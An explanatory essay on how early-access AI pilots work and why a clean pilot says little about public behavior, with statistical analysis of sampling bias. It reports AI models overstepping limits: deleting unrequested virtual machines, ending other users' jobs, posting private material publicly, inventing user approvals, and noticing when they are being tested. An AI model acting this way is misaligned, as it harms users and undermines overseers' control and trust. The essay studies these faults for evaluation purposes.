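# How early-access AI testers differ from the general public, and what their pilots miss

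## Who uses a model before the public does

Before a company releases a new AI model to the public, it usually lets some people outside the company try it. They use it for their own work for anywhere from a few days to several months, then tell the developer what they think. Software companies have run similar beta tests for decades. An AI model is harder to test this way because it has no fixed list of functions, and what it does depends heavily on who is using it and what they ask.

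An early-access partner, or partner, is a company or developer that gets a model before its general release, usually under contract. An opt-in tester is an individual who volunteers to try an unreleased or experimental model. A pilot is the limited period in which a partner or opt-in tester has the model. The public is everyone who uses the model after general release, most of them through a consumer app such as ChatGPT.

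Most early users are businesses, programmers or enthusiasts, and developers do not pick partners to resemble the public. So when developers find nothing worrying in a pilot, they still have to decide how far that result applies to everyone else. Some people regard partners' long and demanding work as good evidence of how a model behaves. Others think they can learn little from it about how the model behaves with the public, and some would rather test a new model on the public's past conversations.

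### From GPT-2 to the programs of 2026

OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, set an early pattern in 2019 with the staged release of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English prose. Because the company worried about misuse, especially disinformation, it published progressively larger versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the staging was meant to leave time between releases to analyze risks and benefits.

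Meanwhile, OpenAI had four institutions study the unreleased full-size GPT-2. Cornell studied how easily generated disinformation fools people, the Middlebury Institute studied use by terrorists and extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas studied whether software can detect the text. Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the samples. OpenAI said that results like these made it more cautious, and that a partner's findings could still change its plan to release the full model. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

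Those partners were scholars whom OpenAI had asked to look for harm, but a year later most of its early testers were customers. In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, which lets developers build a model into their own products, and developers had to request access to the private beta. Reddit, Quizlet and the companion-chatbot maker Replika had piloted it before that launch, according to VentureBeat, and admitted customers paid nothing for the first two months. OpenAI reviewed each product before it could go live, asking who its end users were and how open-ended it was. It considered open-ended text generation especially prone to misuse, which must have tilted the early sample toward narrow, supervised products and away from general chat apps.

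In March 2021, OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers. OpenAI (2021) removed the waitlist that November, citing progress with its safeguards. GPT-3's restricted phase lasted about seventeen months.

Pilots in 2026 are far shorter, and most are commercial. OpenAI collected feedback on real uses of GPT-5.5, released in April, from "nearly 200 early-access partners", according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the document that reports its tests of the model at release. Developers have returned to some of the caution of 2019 with models that are good at hacking. Anthropic confined one of its Claude models to cyber defenders under Project Glasswing. GPT-6 Astra went first to organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program in September, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow within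 days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its full cybersecurity abilities went only to a small group of "alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government, according to Fortune (2026). Schemes of this last kind mainly limit who can use a dangerous ability, rather than try out a model for general release, although their participants are also called testers.

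### How early users get in

Business customers get early access by invitation. For the GPT-5.6 models of summer 2026, OpenAI considered only organizations that already had an account representative, according to its *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. There was no application form or waitlist, and a paid ChatGPT subscription did not help. One user replied to the announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, to ask how to enroll "without being a f500 or famous person".

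In return, these customers mostly get time. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) reports that its partners had Claude Opus 4.6 "days before the rest of the world", which let them work out whether it was ready to ship to their own users on launch day. They also get some influence over the final version, and some publicity when the developer quotes them.

Independent developers and founders of small companies get early access by more varied routes. Pietro Schirano, who runs the design-tool company MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing GPT-5.6 "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). The blogger ndurner's *GPT 5.6 release* lists Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI for a large audience, among those with preview access. A visible following seems to help people get access. Other programs, such as Google's *AICore Developer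 Preview*, are open to any developer with a supported device. Google's program lets developers download upcoming models, try them in their own apps and bypass the usual usage limits.

Some early testers are enthusiasts who opt in, with no promise of how long their access will last. LMSYS, the research group behind a popular website for comparing chatbots, lets visitors try unreleased models under a policy that Willison (2024) quoted. The models have anonymous names, so visitors don't know which company made them. Microsoft offers optional preview and experimental models in its online services, but warns that they may change or disappear without notice and that customers should not rely on them for production work.

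Besides partners and opt-in testers, several other groups see a model early. A developer's own staff use it in their daily work. Red-teamers are paid or invited by the developer to provoke failures, and outside evaluators run their own tests for dangerous abilities or deception. Both groups are assigned to look for problems, whereas a partner mostly wants to know whether the model can do the job. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some outside evaluators the model's written reasoning, or versions with fewer safeguards, and offering all of them pay or free usage in exchange for work under confidentiality agreements. Safety researchers could also apply for access through OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, a program that stopped taking applications in January 2025. Governments are the newest group. Fortune (2026) reported that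 a US executive order of June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which they could see powerful models up to 30 days before broader release.

### One model from pilot to general release

GPT-5.6 is a good example because much of its pilot took place in public. The model came in three sizes, the largest called Sol. The pilot began with an alpha, whose members were not guaranteed a place in the next round. Axios reported that Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, lost access to the model and wrote of going "insane" without it. Most of what alpha testers told OpenAI is private. Early users mostly posted praise, and many of the warmest reviews came from OpenAI's own employees, but the investor Matt Shumer found a competing Claude model better at almost every task he tried.

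The formal preview began on June 26, 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and that OpenAI was keeping the group small at the Trump administration's request. Partners could use the models through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not through ChatGPT. On July 7, according to 9to5Mac, OpenAI said it was expanding preview access globally. It released the models to everyone on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

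GPT-5.6 came with automated checks that could block or delay requests touching on hacking or biology. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that the preview would test whether legitimate users could still get normal work done. That is a sensible question to put to 20 business partners, who will notice at once if the checks interfere with their work.

Four kinds of evidence come back from a pilot like this one:

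- Benchmark scores. Many partners keep their own tests, built from the work they care about. The president of Cursor, which makes a programming tool, called GPT-5.6 one of the strongest models his company had tried on its CursorBench, in a launch quote that the web agency EWM reproduced. Scores are easy to compare across models, but they cover only what the partner thought to measure.
- Written impressions. GPT-5.6 partners sent product feedback to their account representatives. Some impressions end up in launch announcements: Anthropic, introducing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, passed on a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had finished in a day a code migration that would have taken a team more than two months.
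- Bug reports. For technical faults, OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 partners to contact its support staff with the exact error message and, for the API, the request's ID and time. The form suits a request that fails. A reply that flatters the user, or a false claim to have finished a task, produces no error message to copy.
- Usage logs. OpenAI ran automated checks on GPT-5.6's output during the preview, and a flag could lead to a review of related conversations on the same account. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days and has promised to use it only for safety purposes. Logs can hold the faults that nobody reported, but someone has to know what to search for.

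### Capability results and behavioral problems

Most partner feedback concerns capability, meaning what a model can do. OpenAI reported a capability result when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had set a new record on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step work on a computer's command line. A higher score means the model completes more of the tasks.

A behavioral problem is a fault in how a model acts toward people or instructions, such as flattery, deception or doing more than anyone asked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use. Someone had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which the card numbers 1, 2 and 3. When Sol could not find them where it looked, it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, shut down the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged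 that unsaved work on one of them might be gone, and it stopped only when the user objected.

Sol had the skill to clean up a virtual machine in that episode, whereas a weaker model might have given up at the first missing name and done no damage. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the reason it oversteps more often than GPT-5.5, although the rate remained low in absolute terms. Developers can also reduce the problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the successor model GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In a pilot, a partner's benchmark score could rise from one model to the next while this sort of conduct got worse, and the partner couldn't tell from the score alone.

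### Where a pilot can mislead

The developer learned of the deleted machines because an automated monitor was scanning the internal traffic. In a pilot that relies on user reports, the developer could miss the same fault at three points.

A problem might never arise during a pilot. A law firm that uses the model to read contracts will not ask it to delete virtual machines, and 20 organizations working through an API and a coding tool will not produce many conversations like those of a lonely person using a chat app at night. A problem might also arise without bothering anyone. If the deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 had held nothing of value, the user might not have minded, or might even have been pleased to see them gone. Or a problem might bother someone but never reach the people who could fix it. An engineer might complain to a colleague and work around the fault without telling the developer,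 or might write to the developer but have the message stop with an account representative whose job is to look after the customer.

Losses at these points multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault occurs once in every 1,000 cleanup jobs and partners run 5,000 such jobs during a pilot, so it occurs about five times. If one affected user in five minds, and half of those who mind tell the developer, the reporting rate (the share of behavioral problems in the pilot that someone notices and reports) is one in ten. The developer can expect half a report, so it will more likely than not hear nothing. Once the public has run five million of the same jobs, the fault will have occurred about 5,000 times.

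## The case for relying on partner pilots

People who trust partner pilots would say that this estimate of half a report underestimates partners. Partners use the model for their own work, while testers have to invent tasks. They know their trade well enough to tell a real fault from a misunderstanding, and many have used earlier versions, so they notice when something changes. They are also few and known to the developer, so a model that misbehaves can do only limited damage before someone steps in.

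### Four companies and Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic published an account of how four customers had tested Claude Opus 4.6. Harvey makes AI software for lawyers, Shopify runs online stores for merchants, and bolt.new and Lovable let people build apps by describing them. The account is promotional, published on a product blog with a link to the sales team, but it does describe how the companies tested the model.

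The partners had only days to test the model. bolt.new opened a dedicated chat channel, and its staff held back their first impressions to avoid swaying each other. They combined automated tests of build quality, bug fixing and design with hands-on trials, and by the end of the first day they had a shared document full of test apps and comments. Harvey ran the model through BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks, while experienced lawyers tried it out. Shopify's engineers put it into planning routines they had already built around Claude. At Lovable, some staff ran benchmarks while others did "vibe checks", building apps with the new model to get a sense of what it does well and where it fails.

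The results were nearly all good. Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% on BigLaw Bench, with full marks on 40% of the tasks, and was the first Anthropic model to pass 90%. A bolt.new developer gave it a chart bug that the previous model had failed to fix in at least five attempts. On its first try, Opus 4.6 found that the app was sending eight searches at once to an outside service, and that other queries were bypassing the code meant to limit their rate. At Shopify, the engineer Ben Lafferty had it translate a large software library from one programming language to another, and it checked the result against the library's existing tests.

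A test as good as the bolt.new bug would be hard to invent. The bug had several causes in a real codebase, and the developer had already failed to fix it often enough to recognize a correct diagnosis. A beginner with the same broken chart might not have known whether the model or the app was at fault.

Alexandre Pesant, an engineering lead at Lovable, tested how far the new model would get on a side project about subway routes that earlier models had failed at. "I kind of know when things are not going to work," he told Anthropic. A first-time user of a chat app has no such sense. But if a partner picks a task because the old model failed at it, the new model can only do as badly or better. To catch a new fault, the partner has to repeat work that the old model did well. A standing benchmark like Harvey's does some of this, but only for what it measures.

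Anthropic also claims that partners' assessments "directly shape the version of the model Anthropic ultimately ships". Paulo Arruda, another Shopify engineer, agreed: "We're not just passive testers — we're partners in development." Neither named a fault that a partner had found or a change that followed. Anthropic wrote that not all the feedback was glowing, but gave no example, and Lafferty said that this was one of the first such rounds in which he had nothing substantial to report. Arruda came closest to describing a behavioral problem when he said that the model made many additions he hadn't asked for, but these pleased him. Besides the blog post, Anthropic gave external pilot use its own section in the model's system card.

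The short testing time makes the strong claim of influence harder to believe. In a few days, a developer can rewrite a model's standing instructions or choose between versions it has already trained, but probably can't fit in another long round of training and testing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that outside testers had only days with the model and that this was not enough.

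### What real work turns up

Anthropic's experience with its next big model is better evidence for the value of real work. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour safety review that Anthropic held before letting its staff use the model widely. About a dozen quick assessments found no evidence that the model had coherent goals that conflicted with its developers' aims, so Anthropic went ahead in late February.

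In the weeks that followed, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted code-related material it was preparing for an employee on a public website, which the employee had not wanted. Anthropic concluded that its automated tests had trouble imitating the long sessions on networked computers in which these incidents happen. It also found internal signs, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioral tests, that the model was considering whether it was being tested. A model working in a customer's own codebase presumably has less reason to suspect it is being tested.

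The users in these incidents were Anthropic's employees, and automated monitors were scanning much of what the model did. Even so, the employees resembled partners in the relevant ways, as skilled people doing their own work with a model that few others could use. Outside partners had access to some of the same early versions, but their small-scale pilot produced no reports of serious incidents, perhaps because they used the model too little to encounter a rare fault.

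### Two pilots of image generators

Early pilots of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, which generate images from text, were more useful to OpenAI. The DALL·E 2 preview began in April 2022 with a limited number of trusted users. Jang (2022) reports in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that they had made over 3 million images by May 18. OpenAI flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. That is fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 such images, or fewer than 450 if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million.

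This figure reflects the users more than the model. OpenAI had picked users it trusted and closed the accounts of those who broke the rules. It had also asked everyone not to share realistic images with faces and was using text filters to block bad requests. A low rate under those conditions is weak evidence of what the model would make for someone determined to cause trouble. The figure also leaves out every image that users threw away, and people are likely to throw away unpleasant surprises.

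The figure also doesn't measure bias. If every picture of a firefighter shows a white man, no single picture breaks a content policy. But later in the preview, OpenAI credited early users with flagging sensitive and biased images, and said that this had helped it design and evaluate a fix for requests that don't specify race or gender. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the fix. This is close to an ideal case for defenders of pilots, because users noticed a behavioral problem and told the developer, which changed the system before it let in more people.

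OpenAI gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small number of alpha users on ChatGPT and some trusted users on Discord, a chat service. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) analyzes more than 100,000 requests and reports about 3,500 images containing public figures, or under 2.6%. Some of those images reflect the testers' interests, because people like to ask for pictures of celebrities. But the model also occasionally produced public figures whom nobody had asked for by name, which is a fault in the model. Another fault was that the people in the alpha's images were mostly white, young and female.

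OpenAI found these patterns by analyzing the data, without waiting for a tester to complain. Its red-teamers had also come across the unrequested public figures, so in that case the alpha confirmed that a known problem also arose with ordinary requests. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a filter on finished images. It also changed how ChatGPT rewrote users' requests to describe a wider range of people.

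The alpha also exposed a weak safety filter. OpenAI was building software to detect sexual images and scored it on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than chance. A baseline version scored 98.4 on a red-teaming test set but only 63.7 on images from the alpha. After several improvements, it scored 98.8 and 85.1. Judged only by its red-teaming score, the filter would have seemed nearly finished from the start. Part of the gap may come from how OpenAI chose the images for each set, but this is still the clearest argument I know of for testing on real requests.

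### Containment and Project Glasswing

A small pilot can be worth running even if partners find nothing. If a model has a serious unknown fault, it is better for the fault to appear among 50 organizations the developer can call than among hundreds of millions of users. The developer can then add users gradually. OpenAI planned to add up to 1,000 DALL·E 2 users a week, and to speed up as it gained confidence in its safety systems.

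Project Glasswing is the clearest case for containment. On April 7, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

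Outside observers found this persuasive. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have given attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits", meaning attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The developer Simon Willison titled his same-day post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in their software, not in the model, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations.

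Limiting the release also protected the public from the model's own faults. Anthropic noted that it reduced many of the risks from misuse, manipulation and sycophancy (a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests). The company urged partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do harm that was hard to reverse.

Containment has drawbacks, and developers don't always choose it. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the US government's request and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reported. Restrictions that limit harm also limit what anyone can learn. Glasswing's terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity, so Anthropic described its own tests of ordinary conversation as "less relevant" and put them in an appendix.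 Its earlier 24-hour review had the same problem, because keeping the group small meant trying the model in fewer settings.

Mowshowitz suggested using the results of Glasswing to help decide when to give more people access. That is reasonable for hacking, but the program could show almost nothing about how such a model talks to people.

On June 9, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to general users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with extra safeguards. When those safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. General users therefore got the older model for the one kind of work that Glasswing partners had tried, and the new one for most other things. Some of what partners learned could still apply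 to general use, since a model that oversteps while scanning code for flaws may well overstep in ordinary programming. But partners could not learn from a security scan how the model would answer someone in distress.

Anthropic's in-house tests did find a problem in extended conversations about suicide and self-harm. With simulated users, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview, although the margins of error (14 and 13 points) overlap. Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, a kind of advice that clinicians dispute. Anthropic revised the standing instructions in its consumer app before the release. Fable 5 scored 96% with those instructions and 58% without them.

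Glasswing partners could not have found this without breaking their terms. A defender of pilots can fairly reply that nobody asked them to, since Anthropic used partners for security work and its own tests for conversation. That division of labor is sensible, but anyone who defends it accepts that a developer needs something besides partners to learn how a model treats the public.

### Faults that partners get credit for

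OpenAI published one system card on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began and another for the general release. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) already warned that the model tended to overstep, citing the company's evaluations. The later card repeated the warning word for word. Its summary added only that the safeguards on Sol now blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models, and that users could resend a blocked request to a less capable model. OpenAI had asked preview partners whether the safeguards interfered with normal work, so their answers may have prompted the resend option, but the summary doesn't credit the partners with that option or with any other finding.

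The system card for Fable 5 reports three complaints that stood out in comments from both Anthropic's own staff and external pilot users. The model sometimes stopped complex work before finishing, for no clear reason. It wrote densely and explained too little of what it was doing. In rare cases, it also hallucinated that the user had requested or approved a potentially risky action. This last complaint supports the claim that skilled users are good at spotting faults, because users have to know exactly what they approved to catch a model inventing an approval.

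Users of earlier versions had complained more often that the model broke explicit instructions. If Anthropic fixed that between versions, the fix would be an example of the influence it claimed for partners in February, although the company doesn't say their comments led to the change. It also says that none of the feedback was entirely new compared with past models, and that some didn't match its own measurements. All three main complaints are about working with the model on long jobs, which is how a business customer is most likely to use it.

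## The case against: what a clean pilot cannot show

Critics of partner pilots object to what developers conclude when partners report no faults. A lack of reports might mean that the model behaves well, or only that a problem never arose during the pilot or went unreported. These critics can still accept every fault that partners do report.

The objection rests on the idea that a model has no single rate of misbehavior. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, treat the probability of a severe behavior as depending on both the model and the set of prompts. They measured how often models ran on far too long or got stuck repeating themselves, and their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. The equivalent variable in a pilot is the context, meaning the combination of task, language, product and user.

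### An invented pilot

For each context x, let p(x) be its share of the pilot's conversations and q(x) its share of the public's. Let r(x) be the rate at which some behavioral problem occurs in that context, and d(x) the reporting rate there. If the pilot has N conversations, then:

expected reports = N × Σ p(x) · r(x) · d(x)

rate among the public = Σ q(x) · r(x)

Σ is a sum over all contexts. The developer observes the first quantity and wants to know the second, but they share only r(x). Reports can be scarce because r is low everywhere, or because p or d is low in the contexts where r is high.

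Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use a model for only three things:

| Context | Share of pilot (p) | Share of public use (q) | Problem rate (r) | Problems per 10,000 pilot conversations | Problems per 10,000 public conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 5% | 0.01% | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Everyday help | 19% | 85% | 0.01% | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Personal distress | 1% | 10% | 1% | 1.00 | 10.00 |
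| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1.99 | 10.90 |

The problem occurs in about 0.02% of pilot conversations and 0.11% of public ones, more than five times as often. If partners report one problem in ten, a pilot of 10,000 conversations should produce about 0.2 reports. For rare events, the chance of getting no reports is then roughly e^−0.2, or 82%, so the developer will probably hear nothing. Once the public has had a million conversations, the problem will have occurred about 1,090 times, about 1,000 of them with someone in distress.

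Both the mix of contexts and the reporting rate affect the chance that the developer receives no reports. If partners reported every problem, that chance would fall to 14%. If the pilot had the public's mix of contexts but partners still reported only one problem in ten, it would be 34%. With both improvements, the developer could expect about 11 reports and would almost certainly hear of the problem.

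Other invented numbers would favor the pilot. If the problem occurred in 1% of coding conversations and nowhere else, its rate would be 0.8% in the pilot and 0.05% among the public, and the developer could expect eight reports. A pilot full of programmers is good at catching coding faults. This fits what happened with Claude Fable 5, where pilot users and staff complained mainly about long jobs. How lopsided real pilots are has to be measured, but the formulas apply to any mix.

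### The rule of three

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for fellow surgeons who claimed zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of operations. They recommended a formula often called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

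The rule follows from the chance that n independent trials all go well, which is (1 − r)ⁿ if each trial has a chance r of going wrong. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small r, the left side is close to −nr, so r is about 3/n. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can therefore say only that the death rate is probably below 1%.

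By the same rule, a pilot of 10,000 conversations in which nothing went wrong would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. In the invented example, the public's rate is 0.11%, nearly four times that. The rule is sound, but the limit applies only to the pilot's mix of conversations, which is 80% coding. Only 100 of the 10,000 conversations involve distress, so the upper limit for those conversations alone is 3/100, or 3%.

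Under-reporting raises the limit further. A developer that counts only reports measures r × d, so it has to divide 3/n by the reporting rate, d, to get a limit on r. If partners report one problem in ten, the overall limit rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, and the limit for distress rises from 3% to about 30%. A developer that received no reports from this pilot could not rule out that the model mishandles three in ten conversations with distressed people. Among the public, those failures alone would make up 3% of all conversations.

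The developer also has to guess what share of problems testers report, because it has no count of the unreported ones. For medical trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

Searching the usage logs helps, but even a good search can miss rare problems. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) audited about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from the weeks after GPT-5.4's release and found no new kind of misbehavior. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of any new kind at about 0.0004%. But they assumed their audit was certain to catch a problem only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, so they could rule out only rates above about 0.003%.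 A problem just under that limit would occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion conversations.

A pilot can also be too small, even if its mix is perfect. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of a model that seems safe in a small beta test but reveals dangerous information somewhere among billions of later requests. As a partial remedy, they estimate the probability of a bad answer to each test question, which can be above zero even if the model has never given one. They then extrapolate from the riskiest questions to a much larger number. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This could get more out of a small pilot, but the method assumes that test questions and later questions come from the same distribution, so it can't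 correct for a pilot with the wrong mix.

### Reweighting and overlap

Pollsters correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting responses, and a developer could do the same by counting each pilot conversation q(x)/p(x) times. In the invented example, a coding conversation would count about 0.06 times, one about everyday help 4.5 times and one about distress 10 times. Because p × (q/p) = q, the weighted average rate of problems in the pilot equals the rate among the public in expectation, if someone detects every problem.

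Weighting reduces precision because the result now depends on a few heavily weighted conversations. The loss is usually expressed as an effective sample size, the number of random observations that would be as precise as the weighted sample. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a guide to Meta's software for adjusting surveys, gives the usual formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish. It divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For the invented pilot, the effective sample size is 10,000 / Σ(q²/p) = 10,000 / 4.8, or about 2,080.

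Even 2,080 overstates the effective size here. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, but in this example the problem is most common in the conversations with the largest weights. Calculating the variance directly gives an effective size of about 1,050. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports similar discrepancies in a related statistical problem. In two of its examples with the same Kish figure, the true variance was 12% above the formula's value in one and 27% below it in the other, depending on where the large weights fell.

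Nearly all the uncertainty in the example comes from the 100 distress conversations. There is a 37% chance that the problem occurs in none of them, in which case the weighted estimate would miss more than nine-tenths of the public's rate. Weighting also doesn't help if partners report no problems, because multiplying zero by ten still gives zero.

Weighting also assumes that, within a given context, the model is as likely to misbehave in a pilot conversation as in one outside the pilot. That is doubtful for a context like distress. An engineer who pretends to be in crisis to test the model is counted in the same context as someone who really is in crisis, but the two may write very differently and get different answers.

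The other assumption is overlap, which requires that every context found among the public also occurs in the pilot. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey that aims to describe North America but questions only people in the United States. However much the researchers know about their respondents, they can't weight Americans to represent Canada.

Without overlap, q/p can't be calculated because p is zero. Suppose the invented pilot had contained no distress conversations. Even if the developer knew the exact misbehavior rate in all other conversations, it would know nothing about the rate in the 10% of public use that involves distress. The public's overall rate could be anywhere from 0.009%, if the model never misbehaves with distressed users, to just over 10%, if it always does. Project Glasswing's restriction to cybersecurity is a real example of missing overlap.

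A developer can make overlap look better by defining contexts broadly. If "conversation" is the only category, every pilot has overlap, but the category hides the differences that matter. Dividing conversations by task, language, product and type of user makes each category more uniform but leaves many with few or no pilot conversations. Sarig and colleagues warn survey researchers about the same problem, because a category with very few respondents gives each of them a huge weight.

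Selective reporting can make weighting fail even when there is overlap. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) constructs two populations of scores between 0 and 1. In the first, the scores are evenly spread and researchers see a random selection. In the second, high scores are more common but also just enough more likely to be missing that the scores researchers see are evenly spread too. Researchers couldn't distinguish the populations using the observed scores, yet 10% of all scores in the first and 18% in the second are above 0.9. If high scores represented serious faults, and partners were less willing to report serious faults than trivial ones, the true share of serious faults could be nearly twice what the developer's data suggested. The developer could correct for this if it knew the reporting rates, but a pilot that relies on voluntary reports doesn't measure them.

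### Why a larger volunteer group may not help

A developer could respond by letting in far more people, such as thousands of opt-in testers. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out what this can achieve. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of any sample average is the product of three things:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ measures how much the outcome varies across the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but self-selection doesn't, and recruiting more people of the same kind won't reduce ρ. No one can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample contains only the people who joined.

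In a large population, even a tiny correlation between whether people respond and what they answer can make a large self-selected sample no more accurate than a small random one. If f is the fraction of the population that responds and ρ is that correlation, the formula implies that the sample is worth at most about f/((1 − f)ρ²) random observations. From a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people's willingness to say that they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Meng warned that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves," because the apparent margin of error shrinks as the sample grows.

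COVID-19 vaccination in the United States provided an unusually good test of survey accuracy, because researchers could check the surveys against official counts. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, Nature, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults. One recruited Facebook users and got about 250,000 responses a week. Another, run by the Census Bureau, got about 75,000 per round. The third, by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, got only about 1,000 per round, but Ipsos recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had no internet at home.

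By May 2021, the Facebook survey was overestimating the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's survey was overestimating it by 14. The Axios-Ipsos survey was off by about 4 points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) describes a similar result in India, where a survey with about 25,000 responses was less accurate than a designed one with 2,700.

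Weighting did not correct the big American surveys. Facebook's weights ignored education and race, and even after weighting, the share of respondents without a college degree was nearly 20 points too low. The Census Bureau weighted for both, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political views and rural residence played a part, since neither survey weighted for them. A developer that weights its pilot by task and language could make the same mistake if the model's behavior depends mostly on something else, such as how lonely the user is.

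A biased sample can also mismeasure change. The errors in the two big surveys grew between January and May, so both overstated how fast vaccination was rising. A developer that pilots each new model with the same partners and compares the results may therefore get the trend wrong as well as the level.

The size of these errors doesn't carry over to AI pilots, since vaccination was common and most behavioral problems are rare. Small samples aren't inherently more accurate, and two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure. But selection is probably much stronger in a partner pilot than in either big survey, because developers choose their partners, while both surveys invited a random selection of the people they could reach.

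Meng's point also holds for the invented pilot. Suppose it grew to a million conversations with the same mix, and someone noticed every problem. The developer would measure a rate of 0.020%, with a margin of error of only about 0.003 percentage points, but the public's rate would still be 0.11%. However large the pilot grew, its unweighted estimate would be no more accurate than one from about 1,370 random public conversations, which would contain only one or two examples of the problem.

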